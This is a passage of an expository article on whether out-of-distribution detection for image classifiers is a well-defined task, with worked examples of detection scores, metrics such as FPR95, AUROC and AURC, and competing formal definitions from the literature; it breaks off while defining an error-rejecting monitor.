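# Is out-of-distribution detection a well-defined task when a classifier must also be accurate?

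## What the task asks for, and what "well defined" could mean

In machine learning, out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that do not belong with the data a model learned from. The problem arises mostly for classifiers, programs that give each input one label from a fixed list. An ordinary classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs must still output "cat" or "dog" when shown an aeroplane, and it sometimes does so with high confidence. An OOD detector lets the system return "unknown" instead, after which a person might look at the image or, in a vehicle, the driver might take over.

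Someone who deploys a classifier for cats and dogs wants it to label those animals correctly and to reject a photograph of an aeroplane. Researchers disagree about whether these two requirements form one well-defined task. The aeroplane is an easy case, but it is harder to say what the system should do with a cat photographed in thick fog, or with an ordinary photograph of a cat that the classifier mistakes for a dog.

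An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same source as the training data, and its true label is one of the trained classes. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds of departure from that source. Under semantic shift, the input's true class is not one of the trained classes, as with the aeroplane. Under covariate shift, the input looks different from the training data but still belongs to a trained class, as with the cat in fog. Researchers disagree about whether inputs that show only covariate shift count as OOD.

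### From an image to a decision

A neural network passes an image through a series of layers, and the last layer but one produces a list of numbers, the features $h(x)$. (In one common image network, ResNet-18, there are 512 of them.) As Sun, Guo and Li (2021) set out in *ReAct*, a matrix of weights $W$ and a vector of offsets $b$ then turn the features into one number per class, the logits:

$$f(x) = W^{\top}h(x) + b$$

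The softmax function converts the logits into positive numbers that sum to one, which people usually read as probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_i e^{f_i(x)}}$$

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a cat logits of 6 for "cat" and 1.4 for "dog". The softmax probabilities are then 0.99 and 0.01. A photograph of an aeroplane with logits of 2.2 and 0 gets 0.90 and 0.10. The probabilities have to sum to one over cats and dogs, so the classifier cannot assign any probability to "neither".

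Rejection requires a further step. The system computes a score $S(x)$, higher for inputs that look more like ID data, and compares it with a threshold $\delta$. Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2019), in *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?*, write the result as a classifier with one extra output, where $K$ is the number of trained classes:

$$\hat{y} = \begin{cases} \arg\max_k f_k(x) & \text{if } S(x) \ge \delta \\ K+1 \ (\text{"unknown"}) & \text{if } S(x) < \delta \end{cases}$$

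Researchers commonly set the threshold using ID data alone, so that about 95% of ID inputs pass. The system then rejects about 5% of cats and dogs, but it could accept any share of aeroplanes.

### Three scores

The oldest of the scores in wide use is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), simply the largest of the softmax outputs:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_y p(y \mid x)$$

The MSP is 0.99 for the cat above and 0.90 for the aeroplane. One weakness of MSP is that it depends only on the differences between logits. Subtracting 4 from both of the cat's logits leaves the MSP at 0.99, even though the network's overall response to the image is much weaker.

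Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps this information. They define the energy of an input as $E(x) = -\log \sum_i e^{f_i(x)}$ (omitting a temperature parameter, here set to 1) and use its negative as the score, so that higher again means more like ID data:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_i e^{f_i(x)}$$

The cat now scores 6.01 and the aeroplane 2.31, and subtracting 4 from the cat's logits lowers its score to 2.01. The logarithm of the MSP equals the largest logit minus the energy score. Liu and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and compared a CIFAR-10 image with one from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The two images had MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99 but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

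The Mahalanobis score works on the features and ignores the logits. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector $\hat\mu_c$ of each class in the training data, together with one covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$ that all the classes share. The covariance records how widely the features spread in each direction, so that a step along a direction with little spread counts for more. The score is minus the squared distance to the nearest class mean, measured in those units:

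$$S_{\text{Mah}}(x) = \max_c \; -\big(h(x)-\hat\mu_c\big)^{\top}\hat\Sigma^{-1}\big(h(x)-\hat\mu_c\big)$$

With two features, an identity covariance matrix, and means of (3, 0) for cats and (0, 3) for dogs, a cat at (3, 1) scores −1 and an aeroplane at (3, 4) scores −10.

All three are post-hoc methods, which take a trained classifier and leave its predicted labels, and therefore its accuracy, unchanged. Researchers still build on them. For example, *TriScore*, an October 2026 preprint, modifies the standard energy score by first subtracting from each logit its average on ID data.

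### Measuring detection and accuracy

A small invented test shows how the usual measures work. The cat-and-dog system receives six photographs, listed here from highest score to lowest.

| Photograph | Score | Label from the classifier | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat 1 | 0.99 | cat | yes |
| Dog 1 | 0.95 | dog | yes |
| Aeroplane 1 | 0.90 | cat | no label fits |
| Cat 2 | 0.80 | dog | no |
| Dog 2 | 0.70 | dog | yes |
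| Aeroplane 2 | 0.60 | dog | no label fits |

Accuracy is the share of ID inputs with the correct label, before any rejection. Here it is 3 out of 4, or 75%.

With the threshold at 0.75, the system accepts the top four photographs. The true positive rate is the share of ID inputs accepted, 3 out of 4. The false positive rate is the share of OOD inputs accepted, 1 out of 2. (By convention, ID is the "positive" class, so a false positive is an accepted aeroplane.) Both rates change with the threshold, so researchers often report the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, or FPR95. In the example, accepting at least 95% of the four ID photographs means accepting all four, which lowers the threshold to 0.70. The system still accepts one of the two aeroplanes, so FPR95 is 50%. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced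 an early post-hoc method called ODIN, reported a fall in FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen ID input scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ID photograph scores higher in six of the table's eight ID-OOD pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

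None of the detection measures so far uses the last column of the table. Selective classification, an older line of research on classifiers that may abstain, is built around that column. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe a system by its coverage, the share of inputs it accepts, and its selective risk, the average loss on those it accepts. With $g(x) = 1$ for accepted inputs and 0 for the rest, and $\ell$ the loss,

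$$\text{coverage} = \mathbb{E}[g(x)], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x),y)\,g(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[g(x)]}$$

If each wrong label counts as a loss of 1 and the threshold stays at 0.75, coverage over the four ID photographs is 75% and selective risk is one in three. Over all six photographs, coverage is 67%, and the risk is one in two if labelling an aeroplane counts as an error. Geifman and El-Yaniv used only ID data. Their CIFAR-10 network was about 93.5% accurate, and rejecting roughly a fifth of the test images reduced its error on the rest to below 1%.

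Plotting selective risk against coverage for every threshold gives a curve. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, proposed the area under this curve, AURC, as a measure of the score. Their example was a network trained on CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. Its risk fell from about 0.29 at full coverage to 0.06 at half coverage. For the four ID photographs in the table, accepting them one at a time gives risks of 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, which average to an AURC of 0.146. If the mislabelled cat had scored lowest, the AURC would have been 0.0625, the best any score could do with this classifier. Only a classifier without errors could reach 0. AURC therefore depends on both the quality of the score and the accuracy of the classifier. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization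 of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, called it the foremost metric for selective classifiers.

### One score, two problems

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) traces the name "out-of-distribution detection" to Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). That paper posed two problems: predicting whether the classifier will mislabel a given test input, and predicting whether the input comes from a different distribution than the training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel tried the same score, MSP, on both.

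They ran the comparison on images, text and speech. For the first problem they split the test set into correctly and incorrectly labelled inputs and computed the AUROC between the two groups. For the second they set the test inputs against material from elsewhere, such as photographs of scenes, product reviews or random noise. Some of their results:

| Training data | AUROC, correct against mislabelled | AUROC, ID against OOD |
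|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.93 | 0.95 (photographs of scenes) |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.87 | 0.91 (photographs of scenes) |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 0.82 | 0.95 (product reviews) |
| Newsgroup posts on 15 topics | 0.89 | 0.75 (posts on 5 other topics) |
| Newspaper text, parts of speech | 0.96 | 0.80 (tweets), 0.61 (weblogs) |

The main finding was that MSP did better than chance on both problems throughout. But it detected foreign inputs better than mistakes on film reviews, and the reverse was true on newsgroup posts. A good result on one problem is therefore weak evidence about the other, even with the same classifier and score.

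Two details of the set-up matter for the later disputes. First, the foreign inputs were of mixed kinds. A post on an unseen topic has no correct label, but a product review is positive or negative just as a film review is, so by the definitions above it is closer to covariate shift. Second, Hendrycks and Gimpel describe the ID side of the comparison in one place as the correctly classified test inputs and in another as all test inputs. In the six-photograph example, this choice determines whether Cat 2, which is misclassified as a dog, belongs among the photographs that should score high. The AUROC is 0.75 with Cat 2 included and 5 pairs out of 6, or 0.83, without it, although the classifier and the score are the same in both cases.

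Hendrycks and Gimpel also advised later researchers to report the classifier's accuracy next to any detection result, because a classifier that is always wrong makes error detection trivial by one of their measures.

Later work mostly took up the second problem and neglected the first. Liu and colleagues compared their energy score with MSP by FPR95, AUROC and a related area measure on six OOD datasets, and Sun and colleagues reported FPR95 and AUROC on four as their main results. Neither comparison measures whether the score separates correctly classified ID images from misclassified ones. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, noted that researchers generally evaluated OOD detection "in isolation". Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, counted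 four separate fields (misclassification detection, OOD detection, selective classification and uncertainty quantification) with much the same stated purpose but different tests. They found that most OOD papers gave catching the classifier's failures as their aim but tested against an "outlier" label that doesn't depend on whether the classifier was right.

### Three senses of "well defined"

The complaint that OOD detection is ill-defined can mean at least three things, and answering one may not answer the others.

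Calling the task ill defined can mean that some inputs have no determinate right answer. The right answer for the aeroplane is plainly "unknown". Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, say the same of a frog shown to a classifier of cats and dogs, but they call the in-distribution domain in general "not well-defined", because nobody has said how bright or corrupted a photograph must be to fall outside it. Cat 2 raises a different difficulty. It is clearly an ID photograph of a cat, but the system can only output "dog" or reject it, and people who agree on every fact about the photograph can still disagree about whether rejecting it is a mistake. If it is not a mistake, the right answer depends on the classifier as well as the image, because a better classifier would have labelled Cat 2 correctly and should have accepted it.

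Or the complaint can be that two systems have no order of merit. An examination may have a correct answer to every question and still produce no ranking of the candidates, if nobody has decided how many marks each question carries. Sun and colleagues' method has this feature in a mild form. It clips unusually large feature values, and harder clipping (within limits) improves detection while costing some accuracy. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in a thousand classes, moving from a light setting to a stronger one cut FPR95 from 35.4% to 31.4% and accuracy from 74.8% to 73.8%. Is that an improvement? The two numbers do not settle it without a rate of exchange between them. (Sun and colleagues point out a way around the problem in their own case, which is to use the unclipped features for the label. No such escape exists when two systems rest on differently trained classifiers.)

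In selective classification, the choice of best system can also depend on what the user needs. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to choose, which are to maximise coverage at a fixed tolerable risk or to minimise risk at a fixed coverage. If one system has 2% risk at 50% coverage and 10% at 90%, and another has 3% and 7%, the first is better at 50% coverage and the second at 90%. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves that, for two classifiers of equal accuracy, one is better at every point of the ROC curve exactly when it is better at every point of the risk–coverage curve. The proof does not cover classifiers of unequal accuracy, and the paper warns that comparing AUROC across different classifiers can mislead.

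In the remaining sense, a task is well defined only if the available data suffice to learn a good system, however clearly someone has stated what a good system is. Predicting next week's lottery numbers is well defined in both earlier senses, since there will be a right answer and anyone can count the hits, but it fails this one because no quantity of past draws helps. The cat-and-dog classifier may be in a similar position with aeroplanes. Its training data contain none, and as Roady and colleagues note, the possible sources of foreign inputs are unbounded. A method can succeed only if something about cats and dogs, or some assumption about what else may turn up, carries over to inputs nobody has collected.

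### Four views of the task

Four positions on the task recur in the literature. For Yang and colleagues, the task is to recognise the trained classes and reject new ones without losing accuracy on the trained classes. This can be written formally as a classification risk with an extra "unknown" class. Guérin and colleagues, like Jaeger and colleagues, hold that the real task is to catch the classifier's errors, whatever their cause. A third position, which builds on the combined problem that Xia and Bouganis posed, is that the system should accept ID inputs it classifies correctly and reject both misclassified ID inputs and OOD inputs. On this view, the task becomes well defined once somebody specifies how serious each kind of mistake is and how often OOD inputs arrive. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the uncertainty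 and features of a classifier trained only on known classes measure something other than whether an input is OOD.

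## First view: the task is well defined as recognising known classes and rejecting new ones

Field biologists use image classifiers to name the species in a photograph. When the classifier never learned the species, they want the system to refer the photograph to an expert, and in some projects finding such species is the purpose of the work. *Detecting semantic anomalies* (Ahmed and Courville, 2019) gives this example, along with medical tools used on patients with an unfamiliar disease and laboratory systems used on samples with a new strain of a pathogen. In each case, the right response depends on what the image shows and which classes the system learned, not on how good the classifier is.

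That independence is the best argument for treating OOD detection as the recognition of known classes plus the rejection of new ones. The correct answers stay the same when a laboratory replaces its classifier, so any two systems can be compared on the same test. The view also gives a reason not to rely on rejecting uncertain predictions. Boult and colleagues (2019), in *Learning and the Unknown*, argue that "uncertain is not unknown". A classifier may be confident about an input from a new class, as when it gave the aeroplane a probability of 0.90 for "cat".

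### Open set recognition

The idea is older than the name "out-of-distribution detection". Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, contrasted classification, where the system chooses among a given set of classes, with recognition, where a few known classes sit among a far larger number of unknown things. They measured how far a problem departs from ordinary classification by its openness:

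$$\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2 \times |\text{training classes}|}{|\text{testing classes}| + |\text{target classes}|}}$$

Target classes are the ones the system has to identify. The cat-and-dog classifier has two training classes and two target classes. If aeroplanes are the only other class that appears in testing, there are three testing classes and openness is about 11%. With 100 testing classes, openness is about 80%.

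Scheirer and colleagues were worried about classifiers that divide the whole space of feature values with a flat boundary. If everything on one side counts as "dog", the label extends without limit to points that resemble no dog in the training data, and a raccoon can easily fall on that side. They call the region far from all known data open space. Their open space risk is the share of the positively labelled region that lies in it:

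$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_O} f(x)\,dx}$$

Here $f(x)$ is 1 where the system recognises the class of interest and 0 elsewhere, $O$ is the open space, and $S_O$ is a large ball that contains both the open space and the positive training examples. Suppose the region labelled "dog" has an area of 10, of which 6 is open space. The risk is 0.6, and removing 5 units of open space from the region lowers it to 0.2.

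A system could also lower this number by recognising hardly any dogs. Scheirer and colleagues therefore add the empirical risk $R_E$, which measures errors on the training data, and define open set recognition as finding the $f$ that minimises

$$R_O(f) + \lambda_r R_E(f)$$

The constant $\lambda_r$ sets how heavily errors on known data weigh against open space risk, and the definition leaves its value to the user. So the user already had to choose the trade-off between accuracy and detection in what Scheirer and colleagues describe as the first formalisation of the problem. As an alternative, they allowed a hard limit on one kind of error, such as a maximum rate of false acceptances on the training data.

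Distance from the training data is also only a proxy for novelty. Scheirer and colleagues use it because defining open space as "everywhere that isn't dog" would merely restate the recognition problem. Bendale and Boult (2016) extended the approach to deep networks with OpenMax, a layer that estimates the probability that an input comes from an unknown class, and proved that OpenMax bounds open space risk. This limits how much space the system labels but not how many aeroplanes it accepts, since the aeroplanes may all land close to the cats. In a survey three years later, Boult and colleagues judged existing techniques insufficient for unknown inputs, especially in deep networks.

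### Where OOD detection sits among its neighbours

Researchers in several fields try to detect unusual inputs, and Yang and colleagues separate these fields by four distinctions: whether the system looks for semantic or covariate shift, whether the ID data contain one class or several, whether the system must also label the ID inputs, and whether it trains before it receives test inputs or receives all the observations at once.

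| Task | Shift to detect | ID classes | Must label ID inputs? | Receives all data at once? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory anomaly detection | covariate | treated as one whole | no | no |
| Semantic anomaly detection, one-class novelty detection | semantic | one | no | no |
| Multi-class novelty detection | semantic | several | no | no |
| Open set recognition, OOD detection | semantic | several | yes | no |
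| Outlier detection | either | whatever the majority contains | no | yes |

The handwritten digits of MNIST, a standard small dataset, show how little can separate two of these tasks. Train a system on six of the ten digits and test it on all ten. For multi-class novelty detection it has only to flag the four digits it never learned. For open set recognition it has to flag the same four and also read the other six correctly. The accuracy requirement is the entire difference. (Yang and colleagues do make an exception within OOD detection for density-based methods, which model how common an input is and need no class labels.)

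People who hold this view treat open set recognition and OOD detection as the same problem, studied with different conventions. Researchers in open set recognition usually split one dataset into known and unknown classes and discourage extra training data. Researchers in OOD detection usually take the unknowns from other datasets, and many of their methods train on sample outliers.

Yang and colleagues' definition of OOD detection has two conditions, and each needs more detail before anyone can apply it. One is that detection should not harm classification of ID inputs. Even with a post-hoc method, a threshold that rejects 5% of cats and dogs lowers the share that the system labels correctly, and the definition doesn't specify how much loss is acceptable.

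How much this matters depends on whether accuracy and detection compete. *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) reported a strong correlation between a model's accuracy on known classes and its ability to reject unknown ones, and found that a well-trained classifier scored by its largest logit could match or beat specialised methods. If that held everywhere, the condition would make little difference. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) found that on ImageNet the relation depended on the detection score. With MSP, more accurate models wrongly accepted fewer OOD images, in a roughly linear relation. When each model used its best available detector, the relation disappeared. One model first trained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection of classes, then beat every model trained on the thousand-class data alone, despite its comparatively low accuracy of 82%.

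The other condition is that someone must decide what "distribution" means for the application. For most classification tasks, Yang and colleagues take it to mean the distribution of labels, so only new classes count as OOD. They allow that a program built to play one game, or a cautious medical classifier, may need to reject any input unlike its training data, even when the class is familiar. Most generally, they describe OOD inputs as those to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". On that reading, the task is well defined once somebody has decided what the model should generalise to.

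### A risk with one extra label

The most explicit version of the view comes from Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extension of their 2022 conference paper. As in Roady and colleagues' formula, the system gives each input one of the $K$ known labels or the extra label "unknown":

$$h: \mathcal{X} \to \{1, \dots, K, K+1\}$$

This line settles the form of the output. All new classes share the label $K+1$, so the system never has to tell an aeroplane from a boat. The next line describes what arrives at test time:

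$$D = (1-\pi)\,D_{\text{in}} + \pi\,D_{\text{out}}$$

A share $\pi$ of the inputs comes from an OOD source, $D_{\text{out}}$, whose labels lie outside the known classes $1, \dots, K$. An input is therefore OOD only if its class is new, so a photo of a cat in fog is not OOD when "cat" is a known class. This definition doesn't specify $\pi$, which Fang and colleagues treat as unknown, or what $D_{\text{out}}$ contains.

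A loss $\ell(h(x), y)$ then assigns a number to each answer. Fang and colleagues require only that it be zero when the answer matches the true label and positive otherwise. Under this requirement, rejecting Cat 2, the cat that the classifier takes for a dog, is an error because its true label is "cat". The loss may be smaller for "unknown" than for "dog", but the definition doesn't specify by how much.

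Finally, the risk combines the average loss on the two sources:

$$R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,R_{\text{out}}(h)$$

If $\alpha = \pi$, this is the user's expected loss per input. The six-photograph test shows how $\alpha$ affects the choice of threshold when every error counts as a loss of 1. A threshold of 0.65 accepts everything except Aeroplane 2. The classifier then mislabels one of the four ID photographs and accepts one of the two aeroplanes, so $R_{\text{in}} = 0.25$ and $R_{\text{out}} = 0.5$. A threshold of 0.92 accepts only Cat 1 and Dog 1, which gives $R_{\text{in}} = 0.5$ and $R_{\text{out}} = 0$. The lower threshold is better when $\alpha$ is below one third, and the higher threshold is better above it. Even though every photograph has an undisputed true label, which system is better still depends on $\alpha$, which can't be determined from the photographs.

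Fang and colleagues try to remove this dependence by requiring an algorithm to come close to the lowest possible risk for every $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. Only ID errors count at $\alpha = 0$ and only OOD errors at $\alpha = 1$, so one system must be nearly the best at both. No threshold in the example meets this requirement, because the lowest ID risk (0.25) and the lowest OOD risk (0) occur at different thresholds. Fang and colleagues prove that algorithms can meet it only under special conditions on the data and the classifiers. The requirement therefore removes the need to choose $\alpha$ only when a single system can meet it. The ranking of two systems that fall short of it may still change with $\alpha$.

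The same paper also studies AUROC, which doesn't depend on $\pi$ but avoids the weighting problem only because it doesn't measure accuracy on the known classes. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) keeps the weighted risk but limits the output to two labels, in-distribution and out-of-distribution.

### The definitions in OpenOOD

By 2023 the field had benchmarks and hundreds of methods. But Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) reported in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely shared set of tests for detection methods, that earlier work, including the theoretical papers, had never defined which data are OOD relative to a given source, and they supplied two definitions.

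Under Definition 1, a source $D_{\text{OOD}}$ is out-of-distribution relative to $D_{\text{ID}}$ if, for every $\delta$ between 0 and 1, there is a region that holds more than $\delta$ of the OOD probability and less than any positive amount of the ID probability, which means zero. Joining the regions that hold more than 90%, 99%, 99.9% and so on of the OOD probability gives one region that holds all of it and still has no ID probability. In effect, the two sources must not overlap at all.

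The regions, however, contain pairs of an input and its label. If the same photograph of a cat on a sofa appears in a pet collection under "cat" and in a furniture collection under "sofa", the two pairs differ and don't count as an overlap. But a detector receives only the image, so it cannot accept it in one case and reject it in the other. The definition also seems too broad. If the training source contains no fog, a foggy photograph paired with the label "cat" has zero ID probability, which makes it OOD. Zhang and colleagues elsewhere treat such images as in-distribution because their labels are on the list.

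Definition 2 concerns the objective. With $f(x) = 1$ for an accepted input, the detector should minimise a version of open space risk that uses probability in place of volume:

$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int f(x)\,p_{\text{OOD}}(x)\,dx}{\int f(x)\,p_{\text{OOD}}(x)\,dx + \int f(x)\,p_{\text{ID}}(x)\,dx}$$

(The original also integrates over labels, which makes no difference because $f$ ignores them.) At the threshold of 0.65, the detector accepts half of the OOD photographs and all of the ID ones, so the risk is 0.5 out of 1.5, or one third. The risk is zero at 0.92 and still zero at 0.97, where only Cat 1 passes. The formula includes only accepted inputs, so it does not penalise a detector for rejecting cats and dogs as long as the detector accepts one. It also does not penalise accepting Cat 2 as a "dog".

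Scheirer and colleagues guarded against both faults by including a term for empirical risk, which Definition 2 drops. In a remark after the definition, Zhang and colleagues add that the objective of the underlying task "should be considered as well", and that researchers in practice use measures such as AUROC. Of the formal versions, only the $(K+1)$-label risk expresses what the view claims, because Definition 2 covers nearly all of the detection half but nothing else.

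### When is a class new?

All these formulas assume that each image has a true label and that the label is either on the list or off it. Some photographs don't meet this assumption, because one image may show several objects and one class can sit inside another, as spaniels sit inside dogs. Scheirer and colleagues excluded the second difficulty by stipulating that their formalisation has "no nested classes".

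Bitterwolf and colleagues measured how often these difficulties arise. Under their strict rule, an image is OOD only if it contains no object from any ImageNet class, even in the background. They visually inspected 400 random images from each of about a dozen test sets that researchers had been using as OOD data for ImageNet. They ignored unclear images, which made up at most 6.7% of any sample.

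| Test set | What it contains | Images showing an ImageNet class |
|---|---|---|
| Places | scenes from 50 environments | 59.5% |
| Species | animals, plants and fungi | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | classes distant from ImageNet's | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | classes close to ImageNet's | 41.6% |
| Textures | objects with 47 kinds of pattern | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | images chosen to fool a classifier | 20.2% |
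| OpenImage-O | images that human labellers judged OOD | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 110 plant species | 2.5% |

Some of the contamination came from overlapping class names, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. The rest came from single images, such as a striped texture that turned out to be a zebra. SSB, the Semantic Shift Benchmark from *Open-Set Recognition*, relied on distances in WordNet, a dictionary database that arranges concepts from general to specific. It still included "rainbow lorikeet" as a new class, although "lorikeet" was already an ImageNet class.

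These errors changed the results of comparisons. One photograph shows a fruit bat, which is not an ImageNet class, hanging near some oranges, which are. A strong model recognised the oranges and accepted the image, which counted as a false positive. A weaker model guessed "squirrel monkey" with low confidence and rejected the image, which counted as correct. On Species, removing the contaminated images improved FPR95 by 25.6% for MSP and by 33.2% for the Mahalanobis score, so the old test had understated the advantage of the better method. A perfect detector would also have scored badly. If 57% of the supposed OOD images are really ID and the detector accepts 95% of those, its measured false positive rate is about 54%.

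In one way this supports the view, because Bitterwolf and colleagues could identify the mistakes only because they had a definite rule. They used the rule to build a clean test set called NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), with 5,879 individually checked images in 64 classes. Researchers have since adopted it. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), for instance, lists both NINCO and ImageNet-OOD, another hand-checked set of 31,807 images, among its test data.

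But applying the rule took many decisions that couldn't be made from the images alone. ImageNet's orangutan class lists both "orangutan" and *Pongo pygmaeus*, the Latin name of the Bornean species only, so a Sumatran orangutan is new by the Latin name but not by the English one. Bitterwolf and colleagues decided that an image matching any keyword of a class could not count as OOD. They did count the northern elephant seal as OOD, judging it distinct from "sea lion" partly because it lacks external ears. When they couldn't tell whether an ID object was present, they left the image out of the test set, but a deployed system would have to accept or reject it.

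### Context, and who supplies it

Ahmed and Courville had argued four years earlier that OOD detection without a stated context is "too broad to be meaningful". Their example is an image of a kitchen with a bed in the middle. The image is anomalous for a system that classifies scenes, but a system that recognises objects should treat it as an ordinary picture of a bed, despite the strange surroundings. The pixels alone therefore can't determine whether the image is OOD. Ahmed and Courville also consider a liger, the offspring of a lion and a tigress, shown to a classifier that knows only lions and tigers. They suggest that the classifier should split its prediction evenly between the two labels, which a system with one "unknown" output can't express.

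They also questioned the usual practice of treating an entire separate dataset as OOD. Datasets differ in image processing and other incidental ways, so a method might succeed by detecting which dataset an image came from. Very simple baselines did reasonably well on the existing tests. They proposed holding out classes from a single dataset instead. One of their tests uses six kinds of spider from ImageNet, such as tarantula and black widow, and trains the classifier repeatedly, leaving out a different kind each time. The missing kind is then new to the classifier, but its images come from the same source as the others.

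An advocate of this view can accept most of this and reply that a labelling protocol supplies the context. Once the protocol states which classes are on the list, what each includes, and how to treat images with several objects, the true label follows. NINCO is a working example of such a protocol, although its paper doesn't present it as an answer to Ahmed and Courville. The reply seems right as far as it goes, because trained labellers can use such a protocol to answer "Is this image OOD?" in nearly every case.

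However, the protocols can disagree. Ahmed and Courville say that object recognition means identifying the foreground object. The image of the fruit bat near the oranges is OOD under that rule, because the bat is the subject of the picture, but ID under NINCO's rule, because an orange is visible. Both rules are clear enough for a person to follow, and the choice between them depends on the use. Someone searching a photo library for oranges would want the image accepted, while someone surveying wildlife would not want a bat filed under "orange".

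The level of detail in the labels is a similar choice. *SmoothOperator*, an October 2026 study of open set recognition, uses fine-grained classes of birds, cars and aircraft, and one of its datasets arranges them from manufacturer down to model. A new model from a familiar manufacturer is a new class if the labels are models, but a known class if they are manufacturers. A system's label list determines which applies, but only because somebody chose the level of detail when writing it.

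A protocol doesn't determine how systems rank overall. When Bitterwolf and colleagues tested a strong detector on 64 OOD classes, it wrongly accepted 84% of the doughnut images, mostly as bagels, but did far better on other classes. Its average depends on which classes they happened to include, and they doubt that a "true" distribution of OOD inputs meaningfully exists. They therefore recommend reporting the result for every class, so that readers can look up the ones that matter to them.

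### What "unseen" means after pre-training

The cat-and-dog classifier's training data contained no aeroplanes, so "not on the label list" and "not in the training data" described the same images. With a vision-language model, the two phrases can describe different images. These models, of which CLIP is the best-known early example, learn from a very large number of images and accompanying texts. A user then supplies a list of class names, and the model picks the name whose text best matches the image. The list may contain only "cat" and "dog" even though the pre-training data included thousands of captioned images of aeroplanes.

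For these models, "unseen" can usually mean only that the class is not on the list, because nobody can inspect the pre-training data closely enough to promise more. Zhang and colleagues train the classifiers in their benchmark on the ID images alone, but mark CLIP and DINOv2, another large pre-trained image model, as exceptions. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024), a successor to the earlier survey, describes how the definitions, problem settings and benchmarks have shifted, and urges researchers to keep track of which problem they are solving.

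The same ambiguity exists on a smaller scale in ordinary networks. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, note that OOD settings "admit several definitions" and choose a strictly semantic one. They gave two ImageNet classifiers photographs of rangoli, a South Asian floor art, and microscope images. Neither is an ImageNet class, though similar patterns may have appeared in the training data. Images of each kind produced much less consistent internal activity than images of cats, dogs or cars, and the networks assigned them to many unrelated labels. The absence of a label therefore had a visible effect in these networks, but this result may not carry over to a model trained on captions, which may well have learned the word "rangoli" from matching pictures.

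Defining OOD by the label list is practical because anyone can check the list. It also lets a user change an image's OOD status without changing the model. If the user adds "aeroplane" to the list, images of aeroplanes become ID. Whether an image is OOD then depends on the image and the user's list, and the word "distribution" adds little to the definition.

Bitterwolf and colleagues' results suggest that earlier training on a class doesn't by itself help a model reject it. Their best detector used a model trained first on ImageNet-21K, which includes labelled fur seals, and then on the thousand classes of ImageNet, which include "sea lion" but no fur seal. It wrongly accepted 98% of photographs of Galápagos fur seals. A classifier that still had the ImageNet-21K labels identified 92% of them as fur seals. They also checked whether this pre-training helped more with OOD classes it had covered,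 and saw no substantial difference. The reason to reject the fur seal must therefore be that "sea lion", the closest available label, is wrong, since the model has already been trained on fur seals.

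## Second view: the real task is to catch the classifier's errors

If the reason to reject the fur seal is that the label "sea lion" is wrong, the same reason applies to Cat 2, which the classifier labels a dog. A surgical robot or a self-driving car acts on the label it receives, and a wrong label can do the same harm whether or not the object belongs to one of the classifier's classes. Guérin and colleagues conclude that OOD detection is only a proxy for detecting errors. Engineers want to stop a network's errors before they spread through a larger system, and researchers look for unfamiliar inputs because they expect errors there. But anyone with a labelled test set can count the errors directly, so Guérin and colleagues see no need for the proxy when evaluating a detector.

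### The set of inputs a model gets right

Write $f(x)$ for the classifier's label and $\Omega(x)$ for the true one. The scope of the model is the set of inputs on which the two agree:

$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x \in \mathcal{X} \mid f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

A monitor is a component that runs alongside the classifier and rejects some of its outputs. The ideal monitor rejects everything outside the scope and nothing inside it:

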